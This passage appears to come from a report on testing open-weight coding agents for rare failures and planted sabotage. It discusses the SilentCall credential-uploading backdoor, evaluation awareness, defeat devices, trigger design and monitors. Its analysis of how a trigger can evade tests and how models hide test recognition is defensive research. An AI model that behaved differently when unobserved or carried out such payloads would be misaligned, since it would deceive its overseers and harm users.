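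A second set of experiments is closer to the agency's concern because nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no prompt in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

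The forecasts reach further than the rule of three because they assume that the riskiest queries in deployment lie on the same line as the ten riskiest in the test. The rule of three makes no assumption about how risk varies from query to query. With only ten points, an unusual test set can tilt the line. The experiments checked the extrapolation only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

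In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword directly from the model in a single pass. Nobody can do that for "the agent does something harmful", because harm can take countless forms. The agency would have to run each task many times and count the failures. If it runs 100 tasks 100 times each and never sees a failure, every estimated probability is zero, so the score is undefined and the agency has no data points to fit a line to.

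### Estimating what sampling misses

Repeated sampling turns up failures that a single run misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 18%.

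Taking 10,000 samples of every request takes too much compute to do routinely, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model, one that often produces harmful answers, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing and generating text. They sample from this version and correct for the bias by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

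This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the weights, which the agency has but a company testing a closed model through its website doesn't. It also requires an unsafe version that can produce every kind of harmful answer the original can, because the estimate will miss any kind of failure that the unsafe version practically never shows.

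In the same study, Angell and colleagues found that a request's wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B went from about one in eight million to 28%. An estimate for a single request is therefore little help to the agency in predicting what will happen when the next user asks for the same thing in other words. Estimates over many rewrites were more useful. From 30% of the rewrites, the researchers could predict fairly accurately how risky the worst of the remaining 70% would be.

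All of this concerned single answers from models that don't reason at length before responding. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to longer exchanges but haven't tested the extension. A coding agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and the weights for the steps multiply, so I expect the estimates to become much noisier.

Even specialized methods for estimating how often rare events occur sometimes return zero for an event that does happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how to score such estimates. The benchmark task is to estimate how often a tiny model, given random text, will output one particular word fragment next. The true rates lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and earlier researchers had measured them with more than four billion random inputs from each text distribution.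 Methods that search for inputs leading to the rare fragment often find none and report zero.

The usual scoring formulas break down in that case. They compare an estimate with the truth by taking ratios or logarithms, so an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty or no score at all. If q is the true probability and r the estimate, the penalty that Parulekar and Liu propose is the integral from q to r of

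(t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when r is zero. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for guessing too low than for guessing too high by the same factor. The two penalties are about equal when α is 1.5, and higher values penalize underestimates more.

The best method depends on α. Parulekar and Liu's estimator breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten events in a row. It came out ahead or roughly level when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, an older method did better because it systematically overestimates. An agency that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might sensibly choose the older method, even though it is less accurate.

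Dividing failures by runs also gives an estimate of zero for the agency's own result of no failures in 10,000 runs. The rule of three replaces that zero with a figure that is deliberately too high. Parulekar and Liu's estimator isn't yet an alternative for the agency, since they tested it only on models with one to four layers and say its estimates are not a safety certification.

### What the numbers take for granted

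The limit of 0.03% holds only if the grader flags every failure. If it flags each failure with probability s, a clean result limits p × s instead of p, so the limit on p becomes 3/(n × s). A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the agency's figure to 0.06%, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 0.3%. A grader that looks only for deleted files has an s close to zero for exploitable flaws in otherwise working code, so the 10,000 runs set no useful limit on those flaws. Angell and colleagues used AI models as judges and list the judges' mistakes as a source of error. The agency can estimate s by mixing in records with known failures and counting how many the grader flags.

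The trials also have to be independent. Benchmark designers often write a few hundred basic tasks and generate variants of each. If the agency's 10,000 tasks are really 500 tasks in 20 versions, and the agent always handles the 20 versions alike, the agency has effectively run 500 trials and its limit is 0.6%. The large effect of rewording suggests that the agent doesn't always handle variants alike, so the limit is probably between 0.03% and 0.6%.

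The model must stay the same between testing and use. Open weights help because the agency can keep the exact file it tested, whereas a company can update a hosted model at any time. But the agency can easily change the model too, for instance by compressing it, fine-tuning it or giving it new tools. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault of unknown size, and they see no way to regain confidence except another long period without failures. So if the agency finds one failure and fine-tunes it away, the earlier clean runs no longer count in full.

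Finally, the test inputs must come from the deployment distribution. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. They suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release.

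A small mismatch between the test tasks and the office's real tasks can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 1% of the office's tasks involve its live customer database and none of the 10,000 test tasks did. The clean result is no evidence about that 1%, so the agent could fail on every one of those tasks. The upper limit on the office's overall failure rate is then about 1.03%, more than 30 times the 0.03% given by the rule of three, and further tests from the same pool would hardly lower it. Drawing the test tasks from the office's own records would largely fix this problem for natural failures, but not for sabotage, because a saboteur chooses which inputs cause the failure, which breaks the sampling assumption.

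## Why the same bound does not cover sabotage

The step from 10,000 clean runs to a safe office agent is a short argument:

1. The agent did nothing harmful in n tests.
2. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment.
3. So the agent will rarely do harm in deployment, on at most about 3 in n tasks.

The rule of three gives the number, and the sampling premise (the statement about distributions) lets the agency apply that number to the office. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI treats this premise as a goal, arguing that a useful evaluation should reflect the distribution of real deployment.

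For natural failures, the bound's premise is roughly true when the test tasks are drawn at random from the office's own records. If the agent mishandles file names that contain spaces, and 1% of the office's tasks include such names, about 100 of 10,000 randomly drawn tasks will too. A saboteur, however, tries to choose failing inputs that testers won't include.

### How a saboteur breaks the sampling premise

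Let q be the share of deployment inputs that satisfy the trigger, h the probability of harm when the trigger is present, and o the probability of harm when it is absent. The failure rate in deployment is then

q × h + (1 − q) × o

If none of the 10,000 test inputs satisfied the trigger, the clean result limits o to 0.03% but does not limit q or h. If the trigger is set to January 1, 2027, q rises from 0 to 1 on that date. With h near 1, the failure rate then rises from under 0.03% to nearly 100%, even though the agency's bound on ordinary inputs is still correct.

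The publisher can choose a trigger condition that few testers would think to vary, and the number of candidates is enormous. It may also know the tests. The text of every SWE-Bench Verified problem is public, so the publisher can check before release that none of them satisfies the trigger. It can't run that check on private tests such as CAISI's PortBench, but it can still guess that testers working in 2026 will leave the date at 2026.

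The trigger can also arrive after testing ends. It could be a future date, which requires no further action from the publisher, or a phrase that the publisher later places in a web page or software package the agent is likely to read. The office's past records would then contain nothing resembling the trigger.

If the agency could draw its 10,000 tasks at random from everything the agent will ever meet, including next year's tasks, the bound would hold against a saboteur too, because the rule of three does not depend on why an input fails. To have a fair chance of passing, the publisher would have to limit the trigger to at most about 3 in 10,000 tasks. At that rate, an office with 200 tasks a day could still see one harmful action about every 17 days.

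Frequency is a reasonable guide to the damage from natural failures, because most of them are modest accidents. A saboteur chooses the payload as well as the trigger, so a single failure may be enough to do the intended damage. For example, an agent only has to copy an office's passwords to an outsider once.

In practice nobody can sample next year's tasks. Jones and colleagues note that even data from a trial release do not account for changes over time.

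### An agent that steals credentials in 2026

*SilentCall* is an experimental version of the date trigger. Researchers at Armada fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to work as software-engineering agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger is the year 2026 in the system message, where the harness tells the agent the date. The payload is one extra command that uploads the machine's settings, including the user's credentials, to an outside storage address. The address does not exist, and the researchers ran nothing against a real system.

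Each model had three sabotaged versions and, for comparison, a benign version trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. Every version received 1,000 requests twice, with only the year changed.

| Version | Harmful command, earlier year | Harmful command, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, both sizes | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion parameters, cleanest sabotaged version | 0% | 99.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, other two | 0.2–0.3% | 99.6–99.7% |
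| 8 billion parameters, all three | 0.3–0.6% | 99.7–99.9% |

A tester who gave the cleanest version 1,000 requests, all dated before 2026, would have seen no harmful commands and calculated an upper limit of 0.3% on their rate. That limit is right for those dates, but when the same requests are dated 2026, the true rate is more than 300 times the limit.

The other five versions each issued between two and six harmful commands on the earlier dates, so a tester who inspected every command would have caught them. Reading only the agents' replies would have exposed none of them, because no reply in this test mentioned the upload. When shown the same command and its result, the original model, which had not been trained for sabotage, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. In 95–97% of the triggered cases, the harmful command came alongside the command the user's request required, so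 the user still got the work done.

The sabotaged agents also did well on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The 8-billion-parameter agents' average scores ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. The smaller sabotaged agents lost about six points, but this drop came from fine-tuning and would not reveal the sabotage, since the benign version lost about seven.

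Four of the 18 benchmarks were meant to measure alignment qualities such as truthfulness and freedom from bias. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, a sabotaged 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the benign one. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the sabotaged models scored higher than the benign ones. Scores on a test of social bias differed by nearly eight points, but only for the larger model. The researchers had only one benign model per size, so they could not distinguish that gap from chance variation between training runs.

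### Why the riskiest test inputs give no warning

The method of Jones and colleagues forecasts failures that did not appear in testing by fitting a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extending it to larger deployments. But it relies on risk rising gradually from one query to the next, so that the worst queries in a small test are milder versions of the worst ones in deployment.

With a sharp trigger, no queries have an intermediate chance of producing the payload. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 0.3% chance of producing it and a triggered query has a 99.7% chance, roughly the figures for *SilentCall*. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, −ln(−ln p), the two scores are −1.8 and 5.8. If the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries, as in the earlier invented example, the line reaches 5.8 only after about 15 such increases, so the forecast would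 be one query this dangerous in a deployment a million billion times the size of the test. But if the trigger is a date, every query is this dangerous once that date comes.

More ordinary test queries would make the line more precise, but they would not help it predict what the model does when triggered, because the ten highest scores only show how the ordinary policy O fails, and the publisher trained the harmful policy H separately.

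### What leaks at high temperature

The best counter-evidence comes from the same study, whose backdoors sometimes activated without their trigger. This happened more often when the researchers changed the sampling temperature.

The results in the table use temperature 0, at which the software always picks the fragment of text that the model gives the highest probability. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature t, it raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model is 10,000 times less likely to start the harmful command than an ordinary one at temperature 1, it is only 100 times less likely to do so at temperature 2.

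The researchers sampled 1,000 requests without the trigger, ten times each. At temperature 2, the six sabotaged versions issued the harmful command on 2.1% to 4.1% of them. The benign models never issued it in 12,000 attempts. A rule that flags any model issuing the command in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples caught all six sabotaged versions with no false alarms.

Even the cleanest version leaked on 0.66% of untriggered requests at temperature 1.2, which is close to an ordinary setting. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 66 attempted uploads. If the agency ran its tests at that temperature and its grader checked every outgoing connection, a clean result would be strong evidence against a backdoor that leaks this often.

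A clean evaluation is weaker evidence against backdoors in general. The researchers found the leaks by searching for the payload's exact text, which a real tester would not know. Agents also make many innocent mistakes at temperature 2. One sabotaged version chose the right command about 90% of the time at temperature 0 and about 69% at temperature 2, so a tester would have to pick out a few planted commands from hundreds of ordinary mistakes. *SilentCall* suggests that an automatic classifier could do this, but the researchers have not tried it on other payloads. An exploitable flaw in otherwise working code would be even harder to recognize.

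Leakage also varies a lot between training runs. In a larger set of runs on the smaller model, 63 produced a reliable backdoor, and 25 of those issued the harmful command on more than 2% of untriggered requests. An ordinary test may well expose a careless saboteur. But a publisher that knew about high-temperature testing could train against it, much as Khilar trained models to defeat a method for reading triggers from weights. No experiment in the study measures how much such a model would still leak.

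Two more defenses worked in the study. One compares a model's weights with those of its base model. The largest shift in any part of the network was 1.5 to 2.2 times as large in the sabotaged models as in the benign ones. To use this comparison, a tester has to train a benign model with the suspect model's training recipe, which an agency that downloads a finished model from an untrusted publisher doesn't have.

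The other is a monitor that screens each of the agent's commands before it runs. A small classifier sends suspicious commands to a larger model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified them. The monitor stopped all 3,181 harmful commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The harmful commands were all copies of a single payload, so the perfect score may not carry over to other payloads. But because a monitor inspects real use directly, relying on it doesn't require assuming that tests resemble real use.

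*SilentCall* acknowledges that its evidence covers one model family, one payload and one trigger. Its larger model is about 1/350 the size of Kimi K3. One working example is enough to show that a clean result does not guarantee a safe model, but it is a poor basis for estimating how well a backdoor in a much larger model would work or how much it would leak.

### The Volkswagen software

A tester who suspects a date trigger can change the date. The hardest trigger to test for is the condition "this is not a test", because it is absent from every test the model recognizes. It is present in nearly all real work, so q is close to 0 during testing and close to 1 in deployment.

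*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts an example of this problem from car regulation. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation against Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that detected when a car was on a dynamometer, the set of rollers used for laboratory emissions tests. The software then adjusted the engine to produce favorable results. On the road, the cars emitted substantially more pollution.

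The term for such a component in emissions law is "defeat device." Ferrara breaks it down into a means of distinguishing tests from ordinary use, a concealed change in behavior that depends on that distinction, and a resulting gap between the test score and real performance. The change must be concealed, so a model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test has no defeat device, since the evaluator can see what triggered the refusal.

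More dynamometer tests would have given regulators a more precise figure for emissions on a dynamometer. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Because these measurements were realistic, a modest number of them was more useful than any number of laboratory ones.

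Sabotage by a model could be harder to catch than Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The cars polluted more whenever they were in normal use, so measuring emissions on an ordinary drive would reveal it. An agent that sabotages only in real use and only in 2027 would pass a test in 2026 even if that test took place in real use. But a model may also find it harder to recognize a test. An emissions test follows a fixed procedure with physical signs, such as driving patterns that rarely occur on a road, while a language model has to infer from text whether anyone is testing it.

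Ferrara gives a cruder AI example from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental chat model to the LMArena leaderboard and released a different one to the public. The agency avoids that problem by testing the same file it will use.

### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each model a transcript, asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed meant to accomplish a task or to measure performance, and averaged the answers into a score.

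The main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top and four open-weight models between 0.78 and 0.81. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

Li and colleagues point out that asking a model directly should reveal the most awareness of testing it can show, and that a model may not notice a test unprompted. They also assume that models answer honestly. That assumption has little support when the publisher may have trained the model to deceive, so a low score from an untrusted model would not be reassuring.

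A model that tells tests from real use with an AUROC of only 0.8 could still be useful to a saboteur, because the publisher could train it to act only when an input looks overwhelmingly real. The threshold would have to be strict, since a model that mistook even one test in a hundred for real use would very probably fail somewhere in 10,000 tests. As a rough calculation, suppose the model's scores for test inputs and real inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. To have an even chance of passing all 10,000 tests, the model can mistake only about one test in 14,000 for real use. With an AUROC of 0.8, it would then act on about 0.4% of real tasks, or nearly one a day in the agency's office. With 0.89, it would act on about 2%, or four a day.

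These figures depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where a study with 746 transcripts has almost no data. But they show that recognition can be quite poor on average and still good enough for sabotage, because the publisher can miss most opportunities.

Several developers have reported that awareness increases during training. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% in the share of cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness. The figures come from Anthropic's system card, which is the developer's own report on the model's tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment. This reasoning affected how often it misbehaved.

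In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced that habit back through o3's training. They report that awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a phase of capability training. That phase contained no alignment exercises, so it didn't reward the model for spotting alignment tests. On capability tests, the same kind of awareness stayed at zero.

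These counts include only what a model writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two successive Anthropic models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

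*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Awareness that arises by itself and awareness put to use

None of these measurements is evidence of sabotage. All 12 models in the study by Li and colleagues could tell tests from real use to some degree, which would be expected after training on large amounts of text that includes benchmarks and discussions of them. Ferrara's definition of a defeat device deliberately covers both engineered devices, which somebody installed, and emergent ones, which came out of training. The two have different consequences for the agency.

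A model's awareness of being tested, when it arises by itself, has no consistent effect on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. In several scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 reasoned more and more about how it would be graded but still misbehaved about as often as before. Where awareness does make a model behave better, it makes the measured failure rate too low. The agency can look for this bias by comparing runs that have obvious signs of a test with runs that don't.

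A publisher who plants a condition supplies the payload and uses the model's recognition as the trigger, so there is no reason to expect the change in behavior to be small or inconsistent. The publisher would also have a reason to train the model not to mention its recognition, which would remove the sign that most developers look for.

Donnelly and colleagues built a harmless version of such a model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in about 90% of answers on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two sets of exam-style questions, and in about 8% of answers in real conversations. The original model often remarked in its reasoning that such questions looked like test questions, but the trained model did so much less often.

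The symbol hardly ever appeared on two sets of agent tasks, which are closer to the agency's tests. Even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in only 6% of answers on one set and under 1% on the other. The trained habit may therefore have failed to carry over to agent work, rather than the model failing to recognize the tasks as tests. A saboteur could run into the same difficulty.

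Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether anyone could detect the recognition from the model's internal activity. They tried ten linear probes, which look for a particular direction in that activity, and two more elaborate families of methods. They built all of these on the original model, so that none had information about the symbol's meaning. None consistently beat chance, although the researchers consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

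Access to the weights may help in another way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, though only by adding a harmless kind of annotation to its code. By adjusting the model's internal activations, they made it act during a test as it did with real users. An agency that holds the weights could try the same adjustment before its own tests. But the method needs a direction inside the model that represents "test" or "real use", and a planted condition might depend on something else.

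### Realistic tests and replayed traffic

The obvious remedy is to make tests so realistic that the model cannot tell them apart from real work. A "this is not a test" trigger would then either fire during tests or stay silent during real work too. Some evaluators are working toward this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares its test scenarios with records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find what reveals the scenarios as tests.

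OpenAI has gone further by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off users' conversations with an earlier model after a user message and let the new model write the next reply. They examined about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Evaluation awareness in the replays was much closer to its level in real traffic than it was in traditional tests.

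The replays also predicted natural failures fairly well. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Predicted frequencies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, especially in the tools available to the model.

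Those differences matter more for sabotage. A replayed coding task needs files, servers and command results that behave as they did originally, and any discrepancy may show the model that it is in a copy. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools, even in complex settings. But they worked with OpenAI's own models, not a model trained to look for flaws in a simulation.

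Outsiders can use the method to some extent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether evaluators without access to private logs can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues found that such data gave weaker but still informative predictions. An agency that has kept records of its programmers' work is better placed, since it can replay those tasks on its own servers.

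Replaying past traffic cannot test a model under conditions that have not yet occurred. OpenAI describes replays as representative of risks above a certain frequency in current traffic, and recommends traditional tests for rare but severe dangers. Williams and colleagues expected to detect new misbehavior only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic. If sabotage is triggered by a date in 2027, replaying traffic from 2026 will not reveal it, because that date has a frequency of zero in the traffic.

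The agency can combine the two approaches by replaying its real tasks with the date moved forward or other details changed. It can also run the agent on live work under a monitor, so the test is also the deployment. To get past both, a publisher would need a trigger that is missing from the office's records and that the agency did not think to add.

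## How much of the trigger space a test can cover

An agency that wants to test other dates and details can't try them all, so it has to choose. Some kinds of trigger are far easier to cover than others. A trigger on the year has a few dozen plausible values, while a trigger made of three random fragments of text has a million billion.

### Where a trigger can sit

Researchers often sort triggers by how visible they are. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or a grammatical structure. A tester mainly needs to know what to change in the test, so the table sorts triggers by that instead, using round numbers for an imaginary office.

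| Trigger | Example | What the tester has to vary | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | three unrelated words | the wording of the prompt | 10^15 for three fragments of text |
| Date or event | the year 2027, news of an election | the date and any news the agent can read | 20 for the next 20 years |
| User's identity or location | an agency's name, a city | account details, language, network address | 200 for countries |
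| Topic | tax law, missile guidance | the subject of the task | hundreds or thousands |
| Available tools | an email connector | the harness | 50 for single tools |
| Retrieved content | a phrase in a web page or code comment | the files and pages the agent reads | at least as many as for fixed strings |
| Conversation state | three topics in a certain order | several turns in a row | 125,000 for three turns and 50 topics |

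Researchers have built working examples of most of these. Early attacks on language models used rare fragments such as "cf", according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has a harmless backdoor with a longer fixed trigger, a short Latin string that makes the model switch from English to French.

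In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used triggers that depend on circumstances. Their agents deleted files, changed passwords or transferred money in response to a city such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a language, or a formal, bureaucratic style. They did so nearly every time the trigger was present and almost never without it.

A trigger can be in content the model retrieves. Matsuoka describes an experiment, BadAgent, in which something on a web page made a shopping agent buy the attacker's chosen product. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) studies conversations in which the trigger is a word in the model's earlier answer, so the user never has to type it. A test that asks only one question per conversation would miss that kind of trigger.

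### Counting strings, dates and combinations

A token is a fragment of text that a model reads as a single unit, such as a short word or part of a longer one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000, or 10^15, possible strings of three tokens. A test prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping strings of that length, so a million such prompts contain about a billion, or about one in a million of the possibilities. If the publisher picked its three-token trigger at random, the test has about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The agency's 10,000 tasks, at 1,000 tokens each, would cover about one in 100 million of the possible strings.

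Shorter strings are much easier to cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hundred prompts of 1,000 tokens each have room for every token, and ten million such prompts have room for every pair. Each token added to the string multiplies the number of prompts needed by 100,000. Gaperon's trigger is nine tokens long, and there are 10^45 possible strings of that length.

A random string is the worst case for the tester. A publisher that wants a memorable trigger will probably use real words, so a tester can try famous quotations or product names first. Access to the weights can narrow the search further. Khilar tested a method that does this with the help of a trusted base model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", its top candidate was "ledger". Khilar says an auditor could then test the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes. But "ledger" doesn't obviously suggest "Quartz",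 and more than 10^14 four-token strings contain it, so the auditor would need luck or further hints.

Dates are much easier to cover. The agency can give the agent the same task with the year set to 2027, then 2028, and so on. Testing three tasks for each of the next 20 years takes 60 runs, and testing one task for every day of those years takes about 7,300. A backdoor as reliable as the one in *SilentCall*, which fired on over 99% of requests dated 2026, would almost certainly fire during these runs if the test supplied the tools it needs. The date has to be consistent throughout the test environment, because an agent can also read it in file timestamps and commit logs.

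A publisher can also make the trigger require several conditions at once. Twenty years, 200 countries and 50 topics make 200,000 combinations, too many to try one by one in 10,000 tests. If the agency instead picks all three details at random for every test, a given country comes up about 50 times, and a given pair of year and country has about a 92% chance of coming up at least once. A given combination of all three has only about a 5% chance.

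If the agency is running 10,000 tasks anyway, these changes add little work. But the rule of three then gives a limit for the varied tasks rather than for the office's ordinary ones. An agency that wants both limits should keep some tasks unchanged.

### From reaching a trigger to catching the payload

Even if a test includes the trigger, the payload still has to fire and the grader has to notice it. Let c be the chance that the test includes the trigger. As before, h is the chance that a triggered payload fires, and s is the chance that the grader flags it. For a trigger that comes up in one run,

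coverage = c × h × s

If a test that includes the trigger does so in k runs, and each run is a separate chance to catch the payload,

coverage = c × (1 − (1 − h × s)^k)

For a random three-token string, c is one in a million, so even a perfect grader can't raise the coverage above that. If the test sweeps over a range of years, c is 1 for any trigger on one of those years, but the other two factors can still bring the coverage to zero or close to it. If the payload needs a tool that the test lacks, h is 0. If the payload is an exploitable flaw that the grader doesn't look for, s is close to 0.

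Suppose the agency adds a reviewer who spots such a flaw one time in ten, and the payload fires whenever the trigger is present. One triggered run gives a 10% chance of catching the flaw, and 30 give a 96% chance if the reviewer's misses are independent. But a reviewer who has never heard of that kind of flaw will probably miss it all 30 times.

### Conditions the office will actually meet

The agency doesn't have to cover every trigger a publisher could have chosen, because a trigger that never occurs in its office can't do any harm there, even if it is dangerous elsewhere.

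The office has one name, one country, one network and one set of tools, so a test that reproduces them exactly includes every trigger that depends only on them. Fifty tools can be switched on or off in 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, which is about as many as there are three-token strings. But the office uses only one, or perhaps a few, of these combinations. If it later connects a new tool, it should test again, because the earlier test didn't include that combination.

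Matsuoka counts organizational context and tools among the triggers that make exhaustive testing particularly difficult. I agree when the evaluator has to judge a model on behalf of all its users. CAISI's hijacking tests used invented emails, which would not have activated a trigger tied to a real agency's name. CAISI can't reproduce the working environment of everyone who reads its reports, so each agency has to test the model with its own context and tools.

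Even a test in a faithful copy of the office can miss triggers that depend on dates, incoming documents or long conversations. The agency can test a range of dates. But outsiders write many of the documents, and the publisher of the weights could send one that contains the trigger.

### What a saboteur needs from a trigger

The trigger has to occur in real use, so the publisher can't just choose the condition that is hardest to test. Nobody types a random string by chance, so someone has to put it where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a software package. This may be impossible on a network that takes in nothing from outside. Each delivery also leaves a copy that investigators may find later.

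A secret phrase is also hard to control. Matsuoka points out that a trigger is a vulnerability shared by every copy of the model, and that someone else may discover, reconstruct or leak it. If a publisher sabotaged a popular model, a stranger could use the same phrase against companies in the publisher's own country.

The trigger must also rarely occur by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* lists this among its requirements and counts how often ordinary words appear in three collections of chats. "Enzyme" appears in about 0.2% of conversations and "python" in 1–4%. If "enzyme" alone set off a payload, a service with a million conversations a day would set it off accidentally about 2,000 times daily. If the agency's tests resembled those chats, they would include the word about 20 times.

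Requiring two words makes accidental triggering much rarer. If "enzyme" and "inflation" occurred independently, both would appear in only about four conversations in a million, and 10,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of including the pair. In the Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka summarizes, combinations of two or three subject words set off the payload more than 96% of the time, and the accidental firing rate stayed below 0.3%.

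Even a backdoor that fired by accident on only 0.1% of tasks would produce about ten payloads in the agency's 10,000 runs. To have an even chance of a clean result, it would have to fire on at most about one task in 14,000, unless the grader misses the payload. The same limit applies to a model that mistakes tests for real use.

Finally, the backdoor has to survive what people do to the weights after release. Many users run a quantized (compressed) version, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Matsuoka found no public measurement of how reliably one backdoor would survive the many ways of compressing and serving a model. *SilentCall* adds that whoever produces the compressed version can plant a backdoor just as the original publisher can, which is another reason to test the exact file the office will run.

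The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Huang and colleagues trained sabotaged agents to respond to a second trigger known to the defender. In 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the rest, the original trigger still set off the old payload, a weaker form of it, or the new response. When the researchers then trained the agents to ignore the known trigger, nearly all the surviving backdoors stopped working. But agents with two to four backdoors were more resistant, and the first step erased only about 36% of those backdoors.

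In BadAgent, by contrast, the backdoors generally still worked more than 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, according to Matsuoka. The difference may come from the kind of fine-tuning, since Huang and colleagues taught their agents a competing response to a trigger. A publisher can't predict what kind of fine-tuning its model will get, but the agency can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, and without knowing the trigger it can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Even in an agent that had stopped misbehaving, Huang and colleagues found internal traces suggesting that it still recognized the original trigger.

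### Why broad triggers are easier to find

A trigger such as a nationality or an agency's name reaches the model without the publisher having to send it, because it already appears in account details, email addresses and documents. It also identifies the victims, so it is much more useful than a secret phrase to a publisher that wants to harm one government and leave its other users alone.

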